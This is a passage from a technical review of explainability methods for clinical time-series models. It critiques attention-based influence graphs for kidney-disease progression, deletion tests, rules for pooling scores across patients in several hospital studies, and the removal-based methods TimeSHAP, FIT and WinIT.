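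For the other 89%, stage 5 at t6 is recorded as absent. If the network receives that entry as a plain 0, its contribution and every edge into or out of it are zero for these patients. Even among the 86 progressors, only about 26 had stage 5 recorded at t6, so the most prominent chain in the cohort graph applies to fewer than a third of the people whose outcome it seems to explain.

The edge from stage 5 to heart failure is based on even fewer patients. Only 126 patients had heart failure on record, six of them progressors, and the edge also requires stage 5 at t5. It may still matter for those patients, but the graph doesn't show that the edge applies to fewer than one in ten patients.

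How such an edge becomes strong for the cohort depends on the rule for pooling patients' scores, which Li and colleagues do not give. They say that their visit weights are means over patients, but they say only that the graph represents the entire cohort. A mean of signed scores, a mean of absolute scores and a median could each produce a different graph. A median would remove the stage 5 chain if absent entries count as zero. Under any rule that weights patients equally, the graph mostly describes people who did not progress, because they make up 94% of the cohort.

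### Visit weights and the crossing at t4

The cohort reading also includes a curve of the average weight on each visit. TFCAM's curve is a lopsided U, with a moderate weight at t0, low weights from t1 to t4, a rise at t5 and the highest weights at t6 and t7. RETAIN has a shallower version of the same curve, and Chain-of-Influence has a steep one.

Li and Padman report that their collaborating nephrologists found this shape sensible, because the patient's starting condition and the accelerated decline before end-stage disease carry the most information. But for a typical progressor, t7 ends almost three years before kidney failure, so the last two bins usually don't cover the final decline. They may have more influence simply because they contain the most recent data available to the model.

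Li and colleagues also draw separate curves for progressors and everyone else. In both TFCAM and RETAIN, the two curves cross around t4 (months 12 to 15) and then move apart. RETAIN gives late visits more weight for progressors than for the other patients. Li and colleagues suggest that the crossing reflects the appearance of stages 4 and 5 and indicates a period when doctors could intervene.

In RETAIN, each patient's visit weights add up to 1, so each group's average weights do too. If the two groups' average curves differ, they must therefore cross somewhere. The only finding is that they cross near t4, and with 86 progressors that position is uncertain. It is also a poor guide to when doctors could act, because both models assign weights after processing all 24 months.

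The three-level graph covers only t5 to t7 (months 15 to 24), so it omits both the earlier crossing and t0, which has the highest weight among the early visits. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the first 15 months hardly mattered, when the chosen depth had excluded them.

### The patient trace

Two patients with the same main risk factor can have quite different explanations. In the dataset paper, Li and Padman compared SHAP scores for two patients with stage 5 disease whom a tree-based model had correctly identified as high-risk. For one, a high volume of claims raised the risk and a relatively good eGFR lowered it. The other patient's risk was lower, partly because of younger age. A cohort graph with stage 5 at its centre would not show these differences.

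For Chain-of-Influence, Li and Padman draw a graph for one patient at a time. At t7, they keep the $k$ features with the most influence on the prediction. For each of those, they keep the $k$ strongest predecessors at t6, and continue this way back to a chosen starting visit. Their main example uses $k=3$ and goes back to t4.

The arrows in these graphs probably point the right way. Li and Padman's version of the influence formula for efficient computation puts the later visit first in the attention entry, which in PyTorch's layout measures how much the later visit draws on the earlier one.

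The influence formula ranks sources in the same order for every target, so selecting by size with $k=3$ leads all three features at t7 back to the same three at t6, and those back to the same three at t5. The whole graph contains 12 cells of the patient's table, three at each of four visits, with up to nine edges between each pair of neighbouring visits, or 27 in all, plus three into the prediction. If each feature had its own set of predecessors, the graph could grow from three features at t7 to nine at t6 and 27 at t5.

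Raising $k$ would include more features but not every kind of link. The procedure moves back one visit at a time, so it can never find an edge directly from t3 to t7. Only 7 of the 28 pairs of visits are adjacent, so the procedure cannot find three-quarters of a patient's edges at any $k$.

The graph also omits a direct route from early visits to the prediction. Chain-of-Influence averages over all eight visits before predicting, so the representation at t0 feeds into the result without passing through t7. In the graph, only features at t7 connect to the prediction. Extending the trace back to t0 would add the baseline visit, but only as the start of a chain through every later visit.

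A fixed $k$ can also hide features that contribute nearly as much as those displayed. Suppose a patient's largest contributions at t7 are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.21, followed by five claims features at 0.20 each. A top-3 graph shows the first three, which total 1.01, and omits the claims features, which total 1.00. This could easily happen with the kidney data, where eight of the 38 features count claims or add up their cost, and a model may spread its reliance on heavy use of care over several of them. It would help to print the displayed features' share of the total absolute contribution next to each visit.

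Showing more edges quickly makes the graph hard to read. Li and Padman include another patient graph with $k=5$ that goes back to t0. Counted the same way, it can have up to 175 edges between visits.

Li and Padman also trace influence forward from a single starting point. In their example, the user selects stage 5 at t5, and the graph highlights the strong paths from there through later disease severity and use of care to the prediction, and fades the rest. They describe the run of stage 5 entries from t5 to t7 as a self-reinforcing chain, in which each entry amplifies later disease.

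The formula gives little support for that description, because any feature whose contribution stays large produces the same kind of chain. A trace from any other feature with a sizeable contribution at t5 would also lead to much the same places, although highlighting the paths from stage 5 makes them look specific to stage 5.

### What the deletion tests show

Li and Padman check their scores against the model's behaviour by masking parts of each test patient's record and measuring how far the prediction moves. If the scores are faithful, masking a high-scoring part should move the prediction more than masking a low-scoring part.

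They measure the movement in the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. In one test they rank the visits by visit weight and mask every feature at the highest, middle or lowest visits. In the other they add up each feature's contributions over time, rank the features by the total, and mask the chosen features at every time step. These are the average absolute changes:

| What Li and Padman mask | Kidney: high / middle / low | MIMIC-IV: high / middle / low |
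|---|---|---|
| 1 visit or hour | 0.42 / 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.38 / 0.15 / 0.09 |
| 3 visits or hours | 0.89 / 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.32 / 0.16 |
| 1 feature | 0.51 / 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.19 / 0.10 |
| 3 features | 1.02 / 0.43 / 0.22 | 0.96 / 0.38 / 0.20 |
| 5 features | 1.43 / 0.63 / 0.31 | 1.34 / 0.57 / 0.28 |

For a kidney patient with a predicted risk of 6%, a shift of 0.42 would raise the risk to about 9% or lower it to about 4%. A shift of 0.08 would leave it between 5.5% and 6.5%. Masking the five highest-scoring features could raise it to 21% or lower it to 1.5%.

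The order is the same in every row, and the gaps are wide compared with the published margins, most of which are below 0.07. This is decent evidence that the visit weights and feature totals pick out parts of the record that the model relies on, but weaker evidence that they do so for each patient. Since t6 and t7 have by far the highest average weights, the visit test probably comes close to comparing the latest visits with the middle ones. A useful control would be to mask the last visit for everyone, whatever its weight. If that changed the predictions just as much, the patient's own weights would add nothing to a rule that simply picks the latest visit.

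The feature test needs a similar control, because some of the agreement may be automatic. Li and Padman don't specify what replaces a masked value. If it is 0, masking a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have changes nothing. Such a diagnosis also contributes exactly 0 to the scores, so it will tend to fall in a lower group and confirm the ranking without showing anything about the model.

The feature totals are also signed sums, so a feature that contributes 0.5 at one visit and −0.5 at another totals 0, even if the model relies on it heavily at both. The tests record only the size of each change, so they cannot show whether a positive score goes with a higher risk.

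*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that an average deletion score can hide large differences between outcome classes. In the kidney test set, about 267 of the 284 patients did not progress. If masking a high-weight visit moved the logit by 0.42 for all of them and had no effect on the 17 progressors, the average would still be about 0.395, which is within the published margin of ±0.03. Separate results for progressors would be easy to produce, and progressors are the patients a kidney clinic most needs to understand.

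An explanation with a good deletion score may still have missed the informative part of the record. In simulated series with known informative stretches, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found that deletion scores corresponded only weakly to whether the explanation had located those stretches. Simple differences in the height or length of a signal were enough to produce very different scores for the two classes.

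### How to test an edge

Neither deletion test checks the edges. Masking eGFR removes both its direct effect on the prediction and its effect through later visits, so the result doesn't depend on how the total effect divides between the two. The two rankings also don't use the attention matrix $A$, so replacing $A$ with random numbers when computing the edges could change every patient's graph but would leave the table above unchanged.

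One way to test links is to erase attention weights instead of data. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) does this in a model that forecasts a patient's next measurements from the latest value and trend of each variable. It erases the weights on either the three most-attended or the three least-attended variables and compares the effects on the forecast. Each weight in that model links two variables, whereas a weight in the kidney models links two visits. Erasing the weight between t6 and t7 would therefore cut all 1,444 edges between those visits, which would test whether the visits are connected but not which features connect them.

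Another approach is to change an early value and stop the change from spreading through a later visit. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes this calculation for AI agents that take a series of actions. The method changes one action and keeps all later actions the same. The resulting change in outcome is the direct effect, and the rest of the total effect must have passed through the later actions. In an example with a known answer, the total effect of the first step was 0.5, and the method correctly attributed 0.25 of it to the later steps.

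For a kidney patient, the early value might be eGFR at t6:

1. Run the model on the real record, and save its internal representation of t7 at every layer, along with the weight of that visit.
2. Change eGFR at t6 and run the model again. Suppose the logit moves by 0.30, which is the total effect.
3. Make the same change, but put the saved values for t7 back in as the model runs. Suppose the logit now moves by only 0.10.

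The remaining 0.20 passed through t7. If the trace links the right visits, this figure should be large where the attention between the visits is high and close to zero where it is low. The test can't separate the influence of haemoglobin at t7 from that of phosphorus, because the model blends all 38 features into a single representation.

Testing one pair of features requires changing the inputs. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes such a check for forecasting models. If an explanation shows no edge from an earlier input to a forecast, changing that input while holding the rest of the record fixed should not change the forecast. Each edge is tested separately, so the check doesn't require knowing the model's full graph in advance.

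An edge in the kidney models ends at another input, which stays the same unless someone changes it, so the check needs an extra step. A tester could change eGFR at t6 twice, first with haemoglobin at t7 held at its recorded value and then with it held at a reference value, such as the cohort average. If the logit moves by 0.30 both times, the model uses the two values independently, and the edge between them doesn't correspond to anything in its behaviour. If the logit moves by 0.30 and then by 0.10, the effect of the early value depends on the later one, as a reader would expect at a minimum from a strong edge.

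The displayed edges should also show stronger dependence than a fair comparison group, such as edges between cells with equally large contributions at visits with little attention between them. If both groups showed the same dependence, $A$ would add no information beyond the contributions. Each edge needs four predictions, but all edges share the prediction for the unchanged record. Testing all 27 edges in the top-3 graph would therefore take at most 82 predictions, and testing the comparison group would take about as many again.

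## Pooling patient scores into a cohort account: three hospital studies

The edge tests work on one patient's graph at a time. A cohort graph like the one from Li and colleagues also depends on the pooling rule, which can decide which features look important. Suppose a model gives three features these scores in four patients:

| Feature | Patient scores | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median | Variance |
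|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Transfusion | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |

The three features tie by mean absolute value. Blood pressure affects every patient's prediction, but its mean score is zero because two rises and two falls cancel. The median score for transfusion is zero, even though transfusion dominates the fourth patient's prediction.

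*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) compares three of these rules for combining attribution scores inside a network. It notes that positive and negative scores can cancel in a signed average and that absolute values leave few features near zero, and it proposes the variance because the results are sparser. A hospital would probably find the variance a strange choice, since age would score zero if it affected every patient equally.

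Three hospital studies used medians or absolute values, and each shows a different side effect of the rule it chose.

### Medians, and a warning about risk factors

MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*) is a bacterium that resists most antibiotics of the penicillin family. Doctors who suspect it often start vancomycin, which has serious side effects, before the culture results arrive. *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture* (Nigo, Rasmy and colleagues, 2024) trains a GRU to predict whether a patient will have a positive MRSA culture within two weeks.

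Their main data came from 26,233 patients in a Houston hospital system. Each record was a dated series of events, such as diagnoses, procedures, antibiotics and earlier cultures, with no vital signs or routine blood results. The model reached an AUC of 0.911 in Houston, and a version trained on the MIMIC-IV data from Boston reached 0.859.

Nigo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score every event on every day of a patient's history. For the cohort, they took the median score of each frequent feature. Skin abscesses and boils ranked among the top admission diagnoses, which makes sense for a bacterium that often infects skin. Several common antibiotics also scored highly in both cities, but the researchers found those scores hard to interpret clinically. They suggest that an input may stand in for another event, as a course of antibiotics might for an earlier infection.

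They also warn that the scores should mainly be used to explain individual predictions, and that readers should not infer population risk factors from them. They point out that a logistic regression coefficient adds the same amount for every patient with the feature, whereas an event's score in their network depends on when the event happened and on the rest of the record. A median score of 0.1 could come from three patients with 0.1 each, or from three with −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9.

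The medians also depend on who is in the cohort. The researchers limited the number of Houston patients without MRSA so that the two groups would not be too unequal. MRSA grew in about 17% of the Houston culture events and 1.5% of those in Boston, so a median over the Houston data describes a mix of patients that few hospitals would see. Because the network scores only events that appear in a record, each median probably covers only the patients who had the event. A diagnosis could therefore have a high median but play no part in most predictions.

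Nigo and colleagues reviewed ten patients to check the patient-level scores. In their published example, a woman aged 45 to 54 had a predicted risk of 0.541 and later grew MRSA. Ten is a small sample for this check, because if one explanation in ten were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of the bad ones about a third of the time.

### Averages over changing measurements and patients

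In *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026) studied 9,496 people taken by ambulance to hospitals in the Copenhagen region, of whom 372 (3.92%) died within 30 days. Their transformer has a causal mask and updates the predicted risk as new data arrive. For patients who died, they cut the last 2% to 10% of the record so that the model could not learn from the final decline. On the most recent 1,829 patients, the AUC was 0.905 one hour after first contact and 0.962 with the full record.

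The researchers computed SHAP values for each input and averaged their absolute values. For inputs measured over time, they averaged only over the time slots that had a measurement, so that a test's average wouldn't shrink just because the test was rarely done. If a patient has two lactate results in 100 time slots and each has a score of 0.06, the average over all slots is 0.0012, but the average over measured slots is 0.06.

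As a side effect, the rule reflects the importance of a typical measurement, not of the whole series. Suppose the same patient has 100 heart-rate readings that score 0.01 each. Lactate is six times as important as heart rate per measurement, but heart rate contributes 1.0 in total and lactate 0.12.

Millarch and colleagues repeated the calculation at successive times, each time hiding all data recorded after that point. At one hour, the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, scored highest among the continuous series, at 0.0484 per measurement. Lactate was important from 6 to 24 hours. At 12 hours, opioids (0.0564) and infusion fluids (0.0535) scored higher than the coma scale (0.0290). Scores for heart and circulation drugs peaked at three days. Age scored 0.171 at one hour and 0.465 at 14 days.

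They conclude from these figures that fixed characteristics such as age contributed most. But a patient has only one age and may have many coma scores. Four coma scores at 0.0484 each add up to 0.194, more than age's 0.171, so we cannot tell from these figures which of the two mattered more in the first hour.

The rise in age's score is also hard to interpret, because each calculation covers only the patients still under observation at that time, and most stays last less than a week. If 80 of 100 patients have an age score of 0.1 and the other 20 have a score of 0.5, the average is 0.18. When the 80 go home, the average rises to 0.5 without any patient's score changing. Recomputing the one-hour scores for only the patients still in hospital on day 14 would show how much of the rise comes from this change in the group.

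To save computation, Millarch and colleagues analysed at most 500 patients at a time, which they acknowledge may affect the rankings. At the test set's death rate, a random 500 would include about 18 patients who died.

### Absolute values, and the direction they lose

Ambulance teams in London transfer critically ill children from general hospitals to intensive care units. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* (Kapur, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,519 of these journeys, with most vital signs recorded every second. One transformer predicts respiratory deterioration in the next 15 minutes (AUC 0.851) and another predicts cardiovascular deterioration (AUC 0.792). A rule labelled the events afterwards. A respiratory event, for example, required low oxygen saturation together with another abnormal breathing measurement for at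 least a minute. At the chosen alarm thresholds, about 13% of respiratory alarms and 16% of cardiovascular alarms were correct.

Kapur and colleagues used the absolute values of Integrated Gradients because a vital sign can raise the predicted risk at one moment and lower it at another, and signed scores would partly cancel. In the respiratory model, the most influential features were blood pressure measured by cuff, earlier cardiovascular deterioration, exhaled carbon dioxide and diagnosis. Oxygen saturation had more influence on positive predictions, and diagnosis on negative ones. The researchers suggest that the model had learned that some diagnoses carry a lower risk.

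Absolute scores cannot support that last step, because a diagnosis with a large absolute score in a low-risk prediction may have raised the risk while other features lowered it by more. Reporting the average rise and the average fall separately would preserve the direction without letting them cancel out.

They also checked whether spikes in attribution coincided with changes in vital signs. For one 2-year-old patient, attribution spiked when oxygen saturation dropped below 94%, and three more times when blood pressure rose above the 95th centile for the child's age. They take this as evidence that the model's logic matches clinical thresholds.

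Some of the match is probably automatic. Integrated Gradients scores grow with a reading's distance from the baseline, so if the baseline is constant, an extreme reading tends to get an extreme score from any model that uses it. Kapur and colleagues illustrate the check with one child and give no correlation for the whole test set. It would be more informative to know how often attribution surges while the readings are normal, and how often an abnormal reading produces no surge.

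### Averaging edges

None of these studies pools edges. In the kidney models, an edge is the product of two contributions and an attention entry, and the average of a product can differ a great deal from the product of the averages. Here are three pairs of invented patients, all with an attention entry of 0.2:

| Contributions at the earlier and later visit | Mean contributions | Each patient's edge | Mean edge | Edge computed from the means |
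|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the cohort graph has an edge between two features that seem unimportant on average. In the second, each patient has an edge as strong as those in the first row, but the cohort graph has none. In the third, neither patient has an edge, but averaging the contributions before multiplying them produces one.

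Write $X$ and $Y$ for the two contributions and $a$ for the attention entry, and let a bar mean an average over patients. If $a$ is the same for everyone, then

$$\overline{aXY}=a\left(\bar X\,\bar Y+\text{Cov}(X,Y)\right)$$

The covariance measures whether patients with an above-average $X$ also tend to have an above-average $Y$. In the first row it is 0.25 and accounts for the whole edge, 0.2 × (0 + 0.25) = 0.05. In the third row it is −0.25 and cancels the product of the means. When attention differs between patients, its average replaces $a$, and the formula gains another term, $\text{Cov}(a, XY)$.

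Covariance is a property of a group, since one patient has only one $X$ and one $Y$. A cohort graph can therefore contain patterns that no patient's graph has. Suppose that in patient 1 the large contributions (0.5) are eGFR at t6 and haemoglobin at t7, while the cost of care contributes 0.1 at both visits. In patient 2, cost contributes 0.5 at both visits, and eGFR at t6 and haemoglobin at t7 contribute 0.1. With attention at 0.2 again, the edges are:

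| Edge from t6 to t7 | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR to haemoglobin | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| eGFR to cost | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cost to haemoglobin | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cost to cost | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

In patient 1, eGFR is the strongest source of both later features, while in patient 2 it is cost. In the average, earlier eGFR leads to later haemoglobin, and earlier cost leads to later cost. A nephrologist would find this more sensible than either patient's graph because each target has its own source. The influence formula can never produce that pattern for one patient. The pattern is a real association between patients' contributions, so it may be worth following up, but it isn't evidence that the model links eGFR to haemoglobin when it makes a prediction.

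Longer paths have a similar problem. If half the patients have only an edge from A to B and the other half only an edge from B to C, the cohort graph will show a path from A through B to C that no patient has. Reporting the share of patients whose own graph contains the whole path would reveal this, because the share would be zero.

### When few patients have the outcome

An edge can matter a great deal for the few kidney patients who progress and still look weak in the cohort graph. Suppose it has a strength of 0.20 in that 6% and 0.02 in everyone else. The cohort average is

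$$0.06\times0.20+0.94\times0.02\approx0.031$$

An edge with a strength of 0.04 in every patient would rank higher, even though it doesn't distinguish progressors. Separate graphs for the two groups would show the tenfold difference.

Separate graphs are noisier because each averages fewer patients. In a test set with about 17 progressors, one patient with an edge of 1.0 would add almost 0.06 to the group's average. Patients can be split by outcome or by prediction. Splitting by outcome suits a retrospective audit, but the outcome isn't yet known at the bedside. The transport study splits by prediction, which is possible as soon as the model runs but puts false alarms and correct alarms in the same group.

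Splitting the cohort in other ways can also change the account. In *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases*, Trottet, Allam and colleagues (2024) predicted the next disease activity score for people in a Swiss arthritis registry. Averaged over the test set, most of the model's attention went to past clinical measures, which include earlier disease scores, and this share grew as the record got longer. But among patients whose disease activity had improved by at least 20% at the next visit, attention shifted towards medications, demographics and patients' own reports. The overall average fits patients whose disease stays much the same better than those whose disease is about to change, who are arguably of more interest to a doctor choosing a treatment.

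*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* objects to subgroups in general because researchers don't always know which groups to look for. One response is to define the groups by how the model behaves. *Regional Explanations* (2026) divides cases into regions where the model behaves similarly, and measures a feature's importance in each region by how much the error grows without it. The paper reports that Shapley values and LIME, another common way of explaining single predictions, can pick out the wrong features even when the features are independent and the scores are computed perfectly. Its regional scores are meant to be more stable than scores for single cases and more specific than one ranking for everybody.

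### Auditing a model and checking an alert

Pooled scores are most useful for auditing a model, which includes finding shortcuts, or features that predict the outcome for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. In the trauma study, the hospital that first admitted the patient was among the more important fixed features. Millarch and colleagues also found that far fewer patients in the newest data had gone to the region's top-level trauma bay, and they could not tell why. If referral habits had changed, what the model learned about where patients go might no longer hold. A reviewer reading one patient's explanation would probably miss this, because a high score for a major trauma hospital looks reasonable.

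The high scores for drugs may partly reflect doctors' judgement, because doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the most severely injured patients. Millarch and colleagues regard this as a deliberate choice, since experienced clinicians also treat such interventions as signs of severity, but they caution that the scores do not measure the drugs' effects. In the transport study, only about 36% of journeys had blood pressure readings from a line in an artery, and the model's input marks which readings exist. Kapur and colleagues think the presence of a line helped drive positive predictions because staff place lines in less stable children. A hospital with a different policy on arterial lines should check for this effect before using the model.

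An audit can identify a suspicious feature more easily than it can rule one out. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature's mean absolute SHAP value can be exactly zero even though the model depends on it. In the paper's example, the data points lie on a ring and the model uses both coordinates, but the first coordinate's SHAP value is zero at every point. This can happen because SHAP mixes feature values from different cases, so it tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The model's behaviour on those combinations can hide how it behaves on real ones.

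To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. They prove that if a feature's pooled score is small on the shuffled data, removing the feature will have little effect. Shuffling the kidney table would create impossible patients, such as someone with a stage 5 entry and healthy eGFR, but the guarantee depends on including them. This matters for a feature like race because, as the paper notes, earlier researchers exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

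Cohort scores can also suggest hypotheses. Lactate scored as important between 6 and 24 hours, so researchers might ask whether repeating the test in that period improves care, though they would need a separate study to find out.

A clinician with one alert has the narrower task of deciding whether the readings behind it are real and whether they call for action. Kapur and colleagues suggest that the monitor name the main contributors with each alert, so that the team can check a sensor or the position of a breathing tube. The cohort ranking would be a poor substitute for that list. Oxygen saturation stood out in the cohort's positive respiratory predictions, but for one child with a predicted risk of 0.91, the researchers list it after both kinds of blood pressure, earlier cardiovascular deterioration, exhaled carbon dioxide and breathing rate.

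Even one patient's score depends on the comparison group. *VARSHAP* (2025) points out that SHAP usually simulates a missing feature by drawing values from the whole dataset, which can mislead when a patient belongs to an unusual subgroup. For example, suppose a simple model adds 0.1 to its risk score for every point lost on the coma scale, and a patient scores 10. The SHAP value for the patient's coma score is 0.4 if the reference patients average 14, but −0.3 if they are intensive-care patients who average 7. Since the choice of reference group alone can change the value this much, an alert should state which group was used.

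Neither the cohort score nor a single patient's score can be worked out from the other. In the four-patient example, a mean absolute value of 0.2 for transfusion is compatible with a score of 0 for one patient and 0.8 for another. Someone who saw only the fourth patient, whose score is 0.8, would overestimate transfusion's average importance fourfold. Methods that directly measure importance over a cohort avoid the pooling rule, but they still produce one figure for many different patients.

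Medical researchers face the same gap when they study people instead of models. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* traces it to ergodicity, the condition under which statistics for a group also describe each member over time, which often doesn't hold for patients. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six datasets in which more fearful people also tended to avoid more. But some individuals, tracked over time, showed no such link, and a few avoided less when they were more afraid.

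An explanation may not apply even to the same patient's next visit. Trottet and colleagues followed one person with arthritis and, at each prediction, compared that person with the 50 patients the model treated as most similar. At the seventh prediction, the similarity depended mainly on sex, disease scores and the affected joints. By the sixteenth, it depended mainly on one of the disease scores and how long the joints stayed stiff in the morning.

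## Tracing by removing earlier observations: TimeSHAP, WinIT and TIME

We can measure an early reading's contribution more directly by removing it from the record and seeing how the prediction changes. Li and Padman do this to check scores they have already computed from the model's weights, while removal-based methods use the change in prediction as the score. These methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a commercial product whose internals a hospital cannot see.

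Most networks cannot accept a gap in their input, so removing a value means replacing it with another. TimeSHAP, WinIT and TIME, three methods from before 2025, differ in which values they replace together and what they replace them with, and these two choices largely determine what their scores mean.

### TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) extended Shapley values to whole sequences in *TimeSHAP*. They worked at Feedzai, a company that detects bank fraud, where sometimes all they could do with a model was send it inputs and see its predictions. TimeSHAP can remove a whole time step, a whole feature or a group of cells. It replaces each removed value with that feature's average in the training data.

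Shapley values require predictions for every combination of present and removed parts. A kidney patient's eight visits have 256 combinations, which is manageable, but 48 hours in intensive care have about 281 trillion. TimeSHAP reduces this number by scanning backward from the latest time step. At each point it splits the record into an older and a newer part and computes the Shapley value of the older part from just four predictions:

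$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\left[f(\text{old})-f(\text{none})\right]+\tfrac12\left[f(\text{all})-f(\text{new})\right]$$

Here $f(\text{old})$ is the prediction when only the older part keeps its real values, and $f(\text{none})$ is the prediction when every value is an average. Suppose the split falls after hour 30, and the four predictions are 0.11 (old), 0.10 (none), 0.60 (all) and 0.58 (new). The older part scores ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.015. With a threshold of 0.025, TimeSHAP stops there and treats the first 30 hours as one block. That leaves 19 items, with about 524,000 combinations that TimeSHAP can sample from.

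The threshold applies to the net effect of the older part of the sequence. If a drop in blood pressure at hour 5 raised the predicted risk and a recovery at hour 9 lowered it by the same amount, TimeSHAP could group both with the older observations and treat them as unimportant.

TimeSHAP needs a further shortcut to score single cells. It first finds the events and features whose scores exceed another threshold, and assumes that the important cells lie where they cross. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 60 events and 10 features, in which two events and three features matter. The six cells where these cross get their own scores. The remaining cells of each important event form one group, as do those of each important feature. The old events form another group and everything left over forms the last, so the 600 cells become 13 items.

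TimeSHAP's main experiment explained a GRU that detects stolen bank accounts, using data with about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In 1,000 flagged sequences, grouping cut the median number of items from 138.5 to 14. It also made the scores more repeatable, but the variation was still large. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a score fell from 1.71 times its mean to 0.98 times. A user who runs TimeSHAP twice with the same model and long record could therefore get quite different scores.

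On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score and earlier events for the rest. In one sequence of 286 events, the transaction that triggered the explanation scored 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier scored 0.48. A login and a transfer followed that change, and fraud analysts recognise this pattern as a takeover. The client's age also received considerable weight, and a later audit found more false alarms among older clients.

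*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts the method to intensive care models that make a prediction at every time step, and explains each prediction using only the record up to that point.

### Delayed effects: FIT and WinIT

TimeSHAP starts from a prediction and looks for the events behind it. One can also start from an observation and measure its effect on the predictions that follow. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced in the paper that tested RETAIN on simulated spikes, does this for a single time step:

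$$\text{FIT}(j,t)=D\left(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}\right)-D\left(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1,j}\right)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The model computes $p_t$ from the whole record up to time $t$, and $p_{t-1}$ from the record up to one step earlier. For $p_{t-1,j}$, it also gets the new value of feature $j$, while a second network, the generator, fills in the other features at time $t$ with values that fit the patient's past. A feature scores highly if its new value alone reproduces the change in the prediction.

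To test FIT, Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the 50 highest-scoring observations in the records of intensive-care patients whose predicted risk of death had changed sharply. The model's AUC fell by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next-best method, although the error margins overlap. Tonekaboni and colleagues noted that FIT could be extended to delayed effects but left that for later work.

An invented model shows the problem. It predicts a risk of 0.10 until a lactate reading above 4 is two hours old, and 0.50 from then on. A patient's lactate is high at hour 10 and normal at every other hour.

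FIT gives the lactate reading at hour 10 a score of 0 because the prediction does not change then. At hour 12 the predicted risk jumps, and FIT gives every reading from that hour, including temperature, a score of 0.51. Any one of those readings is enough to advance the record to hour 12, when the model responds to the earlier lactate.

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) avoids this by following an observation's effect over a window of later predictions. In Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, the score comes from two removals. Let $i_j(a,b)$ be the size of the change in the prediction at time $b$ when feature $j$ is missing from time $a$ through time $b$. The effect of the single observation at time $a$ is then

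$$I_j(a,b)=i_j(a,b)-i_j(a+1,b)$$

When $a=b$, there is nothing to subtract. The final score averages $I_j(a,b)$ over a window of $N$ predictions that starts at time $a$. For the lactate reading at hour 10 and a window of three, the calculation is:

| Prediction at | Full record | No lactate from hour 10 | No lactate from hour 11 | Effect of hour 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | not needed | 0 |
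| Hour 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hour 12 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The average is 0.40 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13, and all other lactate readings score 0. (Leung and colleagues add up the changes in the probabilities of all outcomes, which would double these figures if the model outputs separate probabilities for survival and death.) A window of two would have missed the effect, so the user needs some idea of how long delays might be.

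Removing all of a feature's readings up to the prediction matters because neighbouring readings carry much of the same information. If lactate stays high from hour 10 to hour 12, removing one reading may change nothing, because the other two remain. For a prediction at hour 14, WinIT assigns the whole effect of 0.40 to hour 10, when the rise began, while Shapley values would assign about 0.13 to each of the three readings. A doctor looking for the onset of a problem might prefer WinIT's result, but the model may still have used the readings that received no credit.

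Leung and colleagues tested WinIT on simulated records with 240 cells, in which a spike changed the outcome two steps later. WinIT's area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.996, and FIT's was 0.002. FIT had scored 0.803 when the outcome changed immediately. With the delay, FIT ranked the decisive cell about 168th on average. Integrated Gradients did no worse with the delay than without it, but scored only 0.421 because it also highlighted later, irrelevant spikes.

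Leung and colleagues compared methods on real intensive-care data from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, using a model that predicts death from 28 features measured hourly. The model's AUC was 0.81. Removing the 50 observations that a method ranked highest for each patient lowered it by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.073 with FIT and 0.020 with Integrated Gradients. But removing an observation at hour 10 also overwrote that feature's later values through hour 48, so more of the record was erased for methods that picked early hours. Leung and colleagues repeated the test with two rules that reduce this advantage. WinIT still came first, but the order of some other methods changed.

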